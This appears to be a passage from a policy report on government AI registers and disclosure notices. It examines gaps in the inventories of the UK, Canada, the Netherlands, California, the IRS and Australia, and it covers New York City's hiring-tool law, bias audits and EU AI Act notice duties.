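Das and Guha use these results to derive four layers that shape what a register shows. *Institutional scope* determines which bodies and systems the register includes. *Schema affordances* are the facts the form has room for. *Reporting realisation* is how much of the form officials complete. These three layers produce the fourth, *public representation*, which is the picture of government AI that readers get.

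The layers help to explain why information is missing and who could fix it. Suppose a reader can't find out how to appeal against a decision that the UK handwriting software affected. If the department never entered the software in the register, the government would have to widen the scope rule or improve the search. If the form has no place for appeals, the government would have to change the form. If an official left that part blank, the government would have to press the department to fill it in.

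### Estimating a total from two lists

Some countries' AI systems are recorded in both a national register and an international repository, so the two lists can be compared. Das and Guha used names, organisations, web addresses, dates and descriptions to find 490 possible matches, then reviewed them by hand and confirmed 81. The overlap was small in most countries. The UK register had 133 records and Public Sector Tech Watch, which covers many European countries, had 135 for the UK, but only six systems were on both. The overlap was larger in Norway, where the two lists had 179 and 65 records, with 48 in common.

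It is tempting to use these numbers to estimate how many systems a government has in total. Ecologists estimate the fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Let N be the unknown total, *a* and *b* the sizes of the two lists, and *m* the number of systems on both. If each list were an independent random sample of the same systems, the share of the second list that also appears on the first should be about the same as the first list's share of the total:

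m / b ≈ a / N, so N ≈ a × b / m.

The results below are the author's arithmetic, and Das and Guha make no such estimate.

| Country | National list (a) | Public Sector Tech Watch (b) | On both (m) | a × b / m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 133 | 135 | 6 | about 3,000 |
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | about 242 |

These estimates of coverage are unreliable because their assumptions fail in several ways. The estimates are less than a tenth of the country's systems for the two UK lists together, and about four fifths for the Norwegian lists.

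The lists don't sample the same systems. The UK register has a rule about public effect and covers mainly central government, while Public Sector Tech Watch has its own rules and includes many pilots. Systems that only one list could have included lower the overlap and inflate the estimate. Missed matches also inflate it, and they may occur when the lists give one system different names, or when one list enters a whole system and the other enters each use separately. With only six matches, a few errors can change the estimate a lot. If Das and Guha missed another six, correcting for them would lower the UK estimate to about 1,500.

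Other errors push the estimate down. Systems that their owners like to publicise are more likely to appear on both lists than systems they would rather not discuss. The overlap would also be larger than chance would produce if the compilers of one list copied entries from the other. Nearly three quarters of the repository's Norwegian records are also on Norway's own list, which copying or thorough coverage could explain equally well. Unpublicised systems missing from both lists would then make the true total much higher than 242.

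The same formula gives about 28,000 for the Netherlands, where only nine systems matched. The errors won't cancel out predictably, so neither figure is even a rough substitute for a census. The data support a more modest claim, that someone who consults only the national register can miss systems already publicly known from other sources. Das and Guha suggest treating the lists as complementary rather than judging one against the other. Since 2023, auditors have used other methods to look for missing systems.

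### What Canada's register leaves out

Das and colleagues studied how officials described the systems in Canada's register. They read all 409 entries to find out what each algorithm does, how it fits into the organisation's rules and routines, and what is left to the judgement of staff. They found a good deal about what the algorithms do but little about the other two topics. Entries typically describe a tool's technical abilities and the time it should save, but seldom cover how staff learn to use it, how often it is wrong, or what happens when an employee disagrees with it.

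Their most troubling example is Fuzzy Search, which the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system on the register. Its entry does not make clear whether officers may ignore a flag or must act on it. A traveller could learn that the system exists and roughly what it does, but not how much a flag affects the decision to stop her.

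Officials also acknowledge uncertainty more openly in early projects, many of which they call pilots or experiments. Once a tool is in regular use, they tend to describe its accuracy and speed, and many entries don't mention errors at all. One system checks identity documents automatically "when certain criteria are met", a phrase too vague to show what happens to a blurred photograph. Das and colleagues argue that uncertainty remains in such cases and that front-line staff are left to deal with it.

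One researcher did the study's initial coding and the team discussed it, but they did not measure how consistently different readers would have coded the same entries. They also worked only from the register, so they can't tell whether border officers have good training and clear instructions that don't appear there. The fields that the study lists cover such things as a system's users, data, developer and results, but none is specifically for training or staff discretion. Departments may have fully answered every question on the form, in which case the fault, in Das and Guha's terms, would lie in the form and not in how departments completed it.

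A missing entry is harder to interpret. Immigration officers have used a tool called Chinook to process visa applications, and researchers have raised concerns about it for years. The register has no entry under that name. Das and colleagues could not establish whether the department had left the tool out or described it under another name, and an applicant searching the register could not tell either.

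### What registers are for

Whether these omissions matter depends partly on what the register is for. Das and colleagues report that the Canadian government said it would reduce duplication and help departments find ways to work more efficiently. An entry that lists a tool's purpose, developer and vendor serves that aim quite well. Several departments have adopted or adapted CANChat, a chatbot from the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, and officials elsewhere could learn of it from the register. A description of staff discretion would add little for such a tool.

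But governments also promise accountability. The Canadian register was meant to fulfil a commitment to transparency. The US inventory was started to improve transparency, coordinate agencies and inform policy. The UK guidance cites the public's democratic right to information, along with practical benefits such as fewer freedom of information requests. The Dutch standard has the most demanding aim of the four, which is to "enable citizens to critically monitor and question the government." By these standards, the criticism of Canada's register is convincing for tools like Fuzzy Search, which direct officials' attention to particular people, but much weaker for the translation and search tools that staff use internally.

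Evidence from the Netherlands suggests that registers may do more for the officials who fill them in than for outside readers. Peljto and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen, who found that Dutch oversight authorities and campaign groups considered the published information of limited use. Only 5 percent of the entries included an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. But filling in the form, which Nieuwenhuizen called a "meaningful box-ticking exercise", made civil servants think about whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. This benefit explains why the UK guidance recommends completing a record even for a tool that a public body can't disclose. People affected by a system benefit only if the official then decides to change something.

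Germany has no compulsory national register. Peljto and colleagues turned the goals of a detailed proposal for a German register into a checklist and applied it to two existing websites, using only what the public could see. One, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI opportunities"), is by its own description the central transparency register for federal administration. It opened in January 2025 with 46 systems in use. By May 2026 it listed 115 in use and 205 at other stages, from planning to being wound down. The other, Plattform Lernende Systeme ("learning systems platform"), lists 1,305 projects but mainly covers research and industry.

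Both sites did reasonably well on basic facts, such as what a system is for and who runs it, but badly on risk. The marketplace gives a risk category without explaining how it was chosen, and the other site gives no risk information. The marketplace also has fields for data protection assessments, but these were empty for every system the researchers analysed. Participation is voluntary, and the researchers concluded that the site mainly helps public bodies exchange ideas. Every item on their checklist counts equally, so, as they point out, a missing logo counts for as much as a missing assessment of fundamental rights. Their method is therefore better at finding particular gaps than at producing an overall grade.

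Much less is known about how registers affect public trust, though governments often give trust as a reason for having them. The UK's Government Digital Service lists an evaluation from March 2026 of how well its records increase public understanding of, and trust in, the government's use of algorithms. It says the work provided insights for future policy, but it does not appear to have published any results. Its short description of the evaluation mentions only an analysis of the published records, which could show whether they are clear and complete. To learn whether the records change anyone's trust, the evaluators would also have needed to ask people who had read them.

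## Checks on the registers, 2023 to 2026

Auditors, journalists and academics have checked the registers for omissions by comparing them with internal records, news reports and officials' accounts.

The first check of the US federal lists looked mainly at the entries. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the lists of 23 civilian agencies. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), 20 of them reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, of which about 200 were in operation, and three reported none. Only five of the 20 gave full information for every entry, while the other 15 left out required facts or got some wrong. Two agencies listed uses that they later decided were not AI. Checking entries for gaps doesn't reveal systems that nobody entered. Later checks have looked for missing systems too.

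### California's two answers

Under a 2023 law, California's Department of Technology must make a yearly inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies. The law defines an automated decision system as one that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, that assists or replaces human judgement and materially affects people. A system is high-risk if the decisions it assists or replaces have a legal or similarly significant effect, including decisions on access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

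The California Department of Technology has surveyed agencies twice under this definition. It reported the first results in *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) and the second in *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (June 2026).

| | First survey (2024) | Second survey (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies on the list | 204 | 182 |
| Agencies that answered | 198 | 175 |
| High-risk systems in use | 0 | 6 |
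| In development or discontinued | 0 | 2 |
| Follow-up | Emailed reminders and offers of help | Interviews with agencies that reported a system |

The drop from 204 agencies to 182 is mostly a change in counting, because the first survey treated the 24 parts of California State University as separate agencies. The six systems in use are:

- COMPAS, which the corrections department uses to plan prisoners' rehabilitation;
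- the California Static Risk Assessment, which predicts whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release;
- a parole tool that recommends penalties for violations and whether to end supervision;
- Proctorio, which flags possible cheating in university exams;
- Turnitin's detector of AI-written essays;
- a Thomson Reuters product that sorts unemployment claims by risk of fraud.

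The corrections department almost certainly knew about its own tools. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* reports that the department has used COMPAS, the program that produced Eric Loomis's scores in Wisconsin, for at least a decade. State regulations require the department to use both COMPAS and the static risk assessment. A prisoner with the highest static risk score, 5, cannot join the state's community re-entry programmes.

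Journalists at CalMatters, which covers California politics, doubted the first result when it came out. They pointed to COMPAS and to the fraud scores that the state's employment department had used at the end of 2020. That department paused benefits for 1.1 million people, and about 600,000 of the claims later proved legitimate. The survey asked only about the past year, so the use of the scores in 2020 doesn't prove that the department answered wrongly. The department refused to say whether it still used them. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that his own department relied on what agencies reported. Even where an agency has a contract for a system, he said, "we don't know how or if they're using it."

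For the second survey, the technology department checked that agencies had completed their forms and then prepared questions for those that had reported a high-risk system. It based them on the law:

- Has the agency switched on the automated features, and does it use them?
- Does the system affect people in a legal or similarly significant way?
- Which areas of life does it affect?
- Do staff act at once on a simple output, or is the output more complex and part of a longer review?

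Staff then met the agencies to go through their answers. According to KPBS, the department credits the higher count to this closer questioning. The inventory describes the meetings but does not state that they raised the count. The department's explanation is hard to believe because staff interviewed agencies that had already reported a system, so the meetings were better suited to removing entries than to finding new ones.

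Agencies put forward 15 systems in all, and six agencies then withdrew seven of them. The transport department withdrew two traffic research tools because they make no decisions about individuals. The California Science Center withdrew its camera system because it had switched off the automated features. Another agency withdrew a cybersecurity product, and the finance department withdrew a tool for analysing bills. The technology department agreed with all seven withdrawals, and most look reasonable.

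So the interviews probably don't explain why corrections officials reported COMPAS in the second survey and not in the first. The technology department answered agencies' questions while they filled in the form and let them add a system after the deadline. Either might have helped, as might press coverage of the first result. The inventory gives no reason for the change.

A bigger weakness is that 165 of the 175 agencies that answered never reported a system, and the inventory describes no interviews with them. An agency that wrongly answers "no" in the second survey can go unnoticed, just as the corrections department could have in the first.

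The second inventory also leaves out:

- generative AI projects, such as one to help businesses file taxes and an assistant called Poppy that drafts documents for state staff;
- the state university's contract with OpenAI for a version of ChatGPT;
- the courts, the legislature, the University of California, local governments and school districts, all of which fall outside the law;
- when agencies began using each system, how many people it has assessed and how often it was wrong.

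Some of these omissions are easy to defend, because an assistant that drafts memos need not affect anyone's benefits or parole. The last item matters more to a claimant, who can read that the employment department monitors false positives but not how many there are.

### Room in the definition

California listed six systems after listing none the year before, under the same legal text. Porat told CalMatters that agencies were left to interpret the law. A narrow reading seems more likely than ignorance to explain why COMPAS was missing from the earlier inventory, though neither inventory gives the corrections department's reasoning. In its 2026 entry, the department stresses that staff never use the score as the only factor and can override it. An official could have concluded from this that people, not COMPAS, made the decisions, but the law also covers systems that only assist a decision.

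The law's list of affected areas causes a similar problem. The technology department notes that tax is not among the six named areas. But the law introduces them with the word "including", and the department accepted entries on unemployment insurance and cannabis packaging, which are not named either. A tax agency could therefore cite the department's explanation to justify leaving out a scoring tool, and a critic could cite a later part of the same document to argue that the tool should be listed.

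Definitions also change. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had to list all regression models in 2023 but not in 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). After such a change, an entry can disappear even though the agency still uses the system.

GAO and the IRS also disagreed about what counts as one use. IRS staff had built a tool to help choose tax returns for research audits, and two other units later began using it to choose taxpayers to audit for suspected noncompliance. The IRS put all three uses in one entry, saying they had a similar goal. GAO wanted separate entries so that the IRS could assess the risks and start date of each. GAO's view fits the purpose of a register better, because taxpayers have more reason to dispute an audit based on suspicion than one done for research.

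### Systems the agency did not know about

GAO's study of the IRS went further than its 2023 review. Between April 2024 and March 2026, GAO staff compared successive versions of the IRS's internal AI inventory, checked the entries for gaps and inconsistent dates, and interviewed officials about systems that seemed to be missing.

The IRS's internal inventory grew from 10 use cases in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. Much of this growth was new activity, since the IRS had started 84 of the 126 in the previous three years. But 43 were older than the first list and were not added until 2023 or later. Staff also listed some newer systems late. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a system to spot possible insider threats among users of its computers, but did not list it until June 2025. Officials blamed such delays on changing requirements and the time it took to tell staff about them.

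Some systems were missing because outside companies supplied them. The IRS uses ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, partly with biometric technology. Officials told GAO they had not known that ID.me used AI for this. The criminal investigation unit had also left out several tools that gather online information for building cases. Its officials knew about the agency's AI policy but did not realise that it applied to contractors' tools.

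Procurement staff had tried some keyword searches for AI in contracts, but as of May 2025 they had not tried to review all existing contracts, and thousands of documents remained unexamined. They warned that keyword searches might miss systems because contracts tend to specify a result rather than the technology that produces it. An official who had tested the searches still thought the approach was feasible. GAO noted that the IRS had recently bought contract software with an AI feature that searches the full text of documents. The software was listed in the inventory, but no one had planned to use it to find other AI.

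Even among the listed systems, many entries were faulty or incomplete. GAO found 62 entries with at least one fault. More than a quarter of the use cases had no benefit listed, and nearly a tenth had no status or stage listed. After staff cuts in 2025, the IRS suspended its review of each entry and accepted partial ones. Officials preferred a partial entry to none. This is sensible for finding systems, but it delays describing them.

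The Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency that lends to and advises small firms, searched too few of its offices for AI. From 2021 to 2023, SBA officials believed they had no AI to report, but GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* found that in 2021 the agency had adopted a machine-learning system to prevent fraud in pandemic loans. Officials explained that they had asked about AI only within the chief information officer's office. In 2024 they introduced a form for the whole agency and soon had an internal list of 21 uses.

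### An incentive to classify low

Officials can also be tempted to understate a system's risk when the definition depends on it. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2024) asked 70 central government organisations for an inventory of their AI systems and interviewed 11 of the organisations in depth. The study left out military and intelligence systems and employees' ad hoc use of programs such as ChatGPT (NL Times, 2024).

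The organisations named 433 systems that they used or had used. Only 5 percent, or about 22, were in the national algorithm register. That figure makes the register look worse than it was, since 167 of the systems were experiments and the organisations had stopped using another 141. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* adds that the government did not have to register every AI system. But even if all 22 registered systems were among the 125 still in use, the register lacked more than four fifths of the 125.

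The organisations rated 30 systems as high-risk. Their own ratings would decide which systems had to meet the strict requirements of the EU's AI Act, so the Netherlands Court of Audit concluded that the organisations had an incentive to rate systems lower. The Dutch government told parliament that it did not share this concern, because all government AI must comply with the law and the country would set up supervision of high-risk systems. The incentive remains, however, because supervisors could correct a low rating only if they found the system, and a low rating makes that less likely.

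An incentive doesn't prove that anyone acted on it. An outside reviewer could test this by rating a sample of systems without seeing the organisations' own ratings. Honest mistakes by officials should make some ratings too high and others too low, so if nearly all the wrong ratings were too low, the incentive would be the better explanation.

The Dutch register has grown since the audit, and Das and Guha counted 1,507 entries in mid-2026. That total can't be compared directly with the 22, because the register also takes simpler algorithms and entries from local government. In August 2025 the Dutch cabinet still called progress on registration insufficient, according to Privacy-Web (2025). The Dutch government has asked its central audit service to test whether the register's entries are accurate and complete. This would help to interpret very short lists, which could come from a ministry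 that had assessed everything it used or from one that had not looked at all. The Ministry of General Affairs, for example, has one algorithm on the register. The Dutch government told parliament that the ministry had assessed everything it used and that only this algorithm qualified.

### Lists that agencies failed to publish

The best explanation for some omissions is that the agency failed to do the work. The SBA promised on its website to publish an inventory by December 2024 and had an internal list of 21 uses, but it published nothing. Officials could not tell GAO why, because the staff responsible had left and nobody had documented their decisions. By then the SBA had paused all its AI uses to review them.

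The SBA published its first inventory in March 2026, more than five years after the executive order that required one. The inventory listed seven uses, each with a 2025 start date, but officials told GAO that all seven were in early development and had no end users. The agency accepted GAO's recommendation to write down who must compile the list and how. A bill before the U.S. Congress would require the agency to submit a plan within 45 days of enactment.

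In Australia, outsiders could not even establish which agencies had failed to comply with the disclosure rule. Since February 2025, most national government bodies have had to publish an *AI transparency statement*, which describes in general terms how the body uses and oversees AI but does not list individual systems. Six months later, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair checked whether an ordinary person could find these statements and learn anything from them (*AI Transparency in Practice*, 2026).

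The researchers found no public list of the statements or of the bodies required to publish them. The information commissioner's office gave them a list of government bodies, and they matched 198 to websites. They ran automated searches across government sites, then searched each body's own site by computer and by hand. They collected 110 statements, including some from bodies that were not required to publish one.

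The Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, counted 92 bodies as bound by it and considered all of them compliant. Weatherall and her colleagues identified another 30 that might be covered but could not find statements for them. The agency regards these 30 as outside the policy, according to *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), published by ADM+S, the research centre behind the study. The agency may be right, since the policy does not cover defence or intelligence and only encourages some government corporations to take part. But outsiders cannot check, because there is no published list of the bodies the policy binds.

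Some published statements also contained almost no information. Nineteen of the 110 repeated or paraphrased the government's instructions and added nothing of substance. The researchers could not tell from five statements whether the body used AI at all. Another 14 bodies stated that they did not use it, which is useful to know if they asked all their staff and suppliers. Weatherall and colleagues note that neither the policy nor its standard sets any consequence for bodies that do not comply.

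### The case for withholding entries

Officials can also lawfully leave systems off a public list. In December 2024 the IRS had 107 use cases on its internal inventory but 49 on the public one. By June 2025 it had marked 65 of its 126 use cases as either too sensitive to publish or exempt research. GAO combines the two groups, so the figure doesn't show how many the IRS withheld as sensitive.

There are good reasons for some secrecy. People who know how a fraud detector works can adapt to it, as the Dutch government argued about its SyRI system. California's employment department gave a similar reason for refusing to confirm that it still used its fraud tool. IRS investigators worried about revealing their methods to people outside law enforcement. When CalMatters asked for a copy of California's separate inventory of high-risk generative AI, the state's chief information security officer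 called sharing it an unnecessary security risk. Knowing which products an agency runs might help an attacker.

These arguments are much stronger for some facts than for others. A fraudster would already assume that an unemployment office checks for fraud, but he could gain a lot from knowing the score at which staff begin to investigate. California has since published much of what the employment department would not confirm. The 2026 inventory names the product and its vendor, describes it as sorting claims into high, medium and low risk, and lists criminal records and phone location among its data, but it does not give the rules or thresholds. The same document names the cybersecurity product that one agency had reported by mistake, so the state does not seem to treat every product name as secret.

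Investigators could roughly test the employment department's earlier claim by comparing the fraud its tool missed before and after the department changed its practice in June 2026. A rise would support the claim, although fraudsters change their methods for many reasons, and the vendor's name had already appeared in the press. A better test would be for comparable agencies to publish their entries at different times and check whether evasion rose at each agency after it published. An agency could also ask two groups of testers to get false claims past a copy of its system, giving only one group the proposed entry. If that group did no better, the agency would have little reason to withhold the entry.

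Security and police systems need a more private check, because the test itself might reveal too much. An auditor with the right clearance could read a sample of the withheld entries and judge whether publishing a name and a one-line purpose would help anyone evade or attack the system. GAO has already worked from the IRS's internal inventory, including its sensitive entries. GAO suggested that investigators submit only a general description of their tools to that inventory and keep the details in a separate one. This would let the agency's AI staff, but not taxpayers, see that the tools exist. The IRS could at least publish how many systems it withholds for each reason, without naming them.

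## Telling the people affected since 2023

A notice goes directly to the affected person, unlike a register. New York City has required employers to give these notices to job applicants since July 2023. The EU has adopted notice requirements that cover much more than hiring, but the main ones do not apply yet.

### What a useful notice would say

To dispute her rejection, Dana would need to know not only that the hospital group uses AI but also what task the AI does, how much its output weighs and how to object. The hospital group could cover all of this in a few sentences:

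> Software will mark your four written answers, two of them with an AI language model, and add up the marks. Our recruiter will open only the 40 applications with the highest totals. If yours is not one of them, nobody will read it unless you ask us to. You can ask by replying to our decision within 14 days.

The sentence about the 40 applications shows Dana how much the total counts without revealing the vendor's formula. The hospital group can write that sentence only if it knows where its recruiter stops reading.

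Even a well-worded notice helps only if people can find it, understand it and act on it, as Wright and colleagues point out in *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York's law. They add that applicants need to know about the alternative to the software. Dana might ask for a human reviewer and get one who is more biased than the software, and no law requires employers to publish how biased their human reviewers are.

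### New York City's hiring law

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers *automated employment decision tools*, meaning software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and that "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must:

- have an independent auditor test it for bias no more than a year before using it;
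- publish a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool;
- tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess;
- publish the type of data collected, their source and how long it keeps them, or supply these facts within 30 days of a written request.

So the notice covers the presence of AI and part of its task, but not how much weight the employer gives the output. Candidates also have only a weak right to object. The law requires the notice to let a candidate request an alternative selection process, but the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) states that employers need not provide one. The rule also lets employers give notice on the jobs section of their website, which someone applying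 through LinkedIn may never visit.

DCWP's rule defines "substantially assist or replace" by what the employer does with the output. The law applies if the employer

- relies on the output alone,
- weights it more than any other criterion, or
- uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

An employer has to comply if it gives a tool's score 34 percent of the weight and an interview and references 33 percent each, but not if it weights all three equally. A score that counts for 49 percent is also exempt if the interview counts for 51. Soon after the rule came out, the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) noted that employers could apparently use a tool without an audit by weighting its score this way. The rule also covers only tools for which a computer at least partly chose the inputs and their importance, so a scoring formula written entirely by a committee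 falls outside it.

### Why a missing notice proves nothing

Imagine four hospitals in New York City that each advertise a clerk's job. None of them has published or sent a notice.

| Hospital | How it screens applicants | Does the law require a notice? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A recruiter reads every application, without scoring software | No |
| B | A tool's score counts for 40 percent and the recruiter's own reading for 60 | No |
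| C | The recruiter reads only the 40 applications with the highest scores, but the managers believe she works as at hospital B | Yes |
| D | As at hospital C, and the managers know that the law applies | Yes |

Dana would see no disclosure from any of the four hospitals. Hospital A has nothing to disclose, C has made a mistake and D is breaking the law on purpose, but she could tell them apart only by learning how each recruiter works. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, a term that describes what the public can know rather than how the employer has behaved.

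Their study shows how much this limits outside research. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, as job seekers would. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers verified the students' findings and then wrote to the employers, which brought in two more audit reports. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with jobs open in the city.

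These counts don't give a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers were required to publish. If a tenth were, 18 reports would mean that nearly half complied (18 of 39), but if half were, only about 9 percent did (18 of 196). The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and those employers may screen differently from warehouses or restaurants.

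The employers' replies suggest that the scope rule is one reason for the silence. Of the 26 that completed the researchers' questionnaire, 23 said the law did not apply to them. To comply, one of the others had stopped using such tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere. This may be the law's clearest effect in the study, and the students could not see it from outside.

Employers that did publish something often made it hard to use. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages in search of notices and 19 in search of audit reports. Only three notices mentioned the types of data that the employer collected and used. Some supposed notices only said that the company did not use such tools, or that it did not rely solely on them, which is not enough to exempt an employer from the law. One employer posted an audit of its tool under a long disclaimer saying that the law did not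 cover the tool.

Wright and colleagues would define the law's scope by the tool's purpose, so that it covered any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Illinois has moved in this direction. *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that employers there have had to notify employees since January 2026 when they use AI for covered employment purposes. The state's draft rules would require notice whenever AI influences or facilitates an employment decision, and their examples include CV screening and targeted job advertisements. Under that test, hospitals B, C and D would all have to give notice. Hospital D could still stay silent and look like hospital A, but an inspector would only have to establish that the hospital had the software, not how far a recruiter relied on it.

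### What the published audits contain

A published audit confirms that an employer or vendor has a tool, but it often doesn't show when the employer began using it or for which jobs. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found 44 reports, which covered 116 audits of particular tools and positions. The law requires the date on which the employer first used the tool, but they could not find one in 86 percent of the audits. In 62 percent, they could not tell which jobs the employer used the tool for.

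The main content of an audit is a set of *impact ratios*. For a tool that selects applicants,

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratios but sets no minimum.

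The two studies' findings can both be right, even though Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386 and Gerchick and colleagues found at least one in 53 percent of audits. Much of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits. A full audit has 23 ratios, for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and the 14 combinations. If 9 in 386 ratios fell below 0.8 at random, about 42 percent of full audits would contain at least one. This is only a rough check, because real ratios are not independent of each other and many audits leave out small groups.

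Neither figure is good evidence about tools in general, because employers have a reason to hide bad results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue for discrimination, and a suit could cost the employer far more than the city's fines, which run from $500 to $1,500 for each repeat violation. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though perhaps only because it had stopped using the tool.

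The published ratios can also mislead. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and auditors left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants are unknown, then the group's true selection rate lies between

s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x),

on the assumption that all the unknown applicants belong to that group. Take a group with 45 of 100 selected, where the most selected group's rate is 50 percent. The reported ratio is 0.90. With 50 unknown applicants, it could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. Of the ratios that they could test in this way, 70 percent might really be below 0.8. As they acknowledge, the unknown applicants are unlikely all to come from one group. When they instead spread them across groups in the same proportions as the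 known applicants, the figure fell to 28 percent.

For tools that give scores, DCWP's rule compares the share of each group that scores above the median, even though employers set their own cut-offs. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for Dana's job, and 100 of each score above the median. The rates are equal, so the ratio is 1.0. But if the recruiter opens 40 applications, 30 from men and 10 from women, the selection rates are 15 and 5 percent and the ratio is 0.33. Some audits did not use real applicants. In at least one, the auditor tested the tool on scores from a random number generator, which can't show how the tool treats people.

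### What the city checked

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. Its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* invites people to report an employer that used a tool without the required audit or notice. But an applicant who received no notice will seldom know that the employer used one.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the law's first two years. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that operators told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Timko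 and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and so gains from stricter enforcement.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies posted the results. The comparison reflects badly on DCWP, but both reviews covered only companies that had already published an audit, so neither tested employers like hospitals C and D.

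DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But under null compliance, there would be little evidence even if violations were common. DCWP agreed to add interviews and demonstrations of the tools to its reviews. It declined to look into why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that DCWP had this power but rarely used it. The law's text supports the Comptroller's reading, since the provision that lets the city go to court over violations does not mention complaints, though the law grants no specific power to inspect a tool.

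The city's approach may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to its corporate clients, reports that a new commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early priority and that DCWP has more money, staff and technical expertise. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas, so DCWP could ask hospital C how its recruiter works.

### The EU's duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets separate duties towards workers, people subject to decisions and people who talk to a machine. The strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include tools for recruitment and for assessing individuals' creditworthiness.

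| Provision | Who must be able to learn what | In force? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 26(7) | Workers and their representatives, that their employer will use a high-risk system on them | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(11) | Anyone about whom a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions, that they are subject to it | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 50(1) | Anyone who interacts directly with an AI system, that it is AI, unless this is obvious | Since 2 August 2026 |
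| Article 86 | Anyone whom a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly harms, what role the system played and the main elements of the decision | Unclear |

The December 2027 date comes from a 2026 amendment that postponed the high-risk rules. Article 86 is in a different chapter and appears to have kept its original date of August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Anyone who invoked Article 86 now would probably face a dispute over whether it is in force.

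Article 26(11) avoids New York's problem of distinguishing 34 from 33 percent, because it also covers systems that merely assist a decision. The Act exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence the outcome, but not those that profile people, and scoring Dana's application would normally count as profiling. The article itself requires the hospital group to tell her only that she is subject to the system. An explanatory recital adds that the notice should give the system's purpose, the type of decision and her right to an explanation. To learn how much the score counted, she would have to ask under Article 86 after being rejected.

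Article 50(1) gives people even less to act on, because someone who learns that she is talking to a chatbot gains no right to speak to a human. New York City may go further. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) describes a rule DCWP proposed in October 2026 that would require companies to tell customers promptly when they are dealing with an automated system and give them a way to reach a person.

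Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an older EU law, a person subject to a fully automated decision with significant effects already has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Case C-203/22 began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, and the dispute reached the EU Court of Justice.

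The court ruled in February 2025 that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not meet this requirement. The judges suggested that it might be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result. For Dana, that would mean being told that five more marks on her second answer would have put her application in front of the recruiter.

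The court also addressed trade secrecy, which had defeated Loomis in Wisconsin. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

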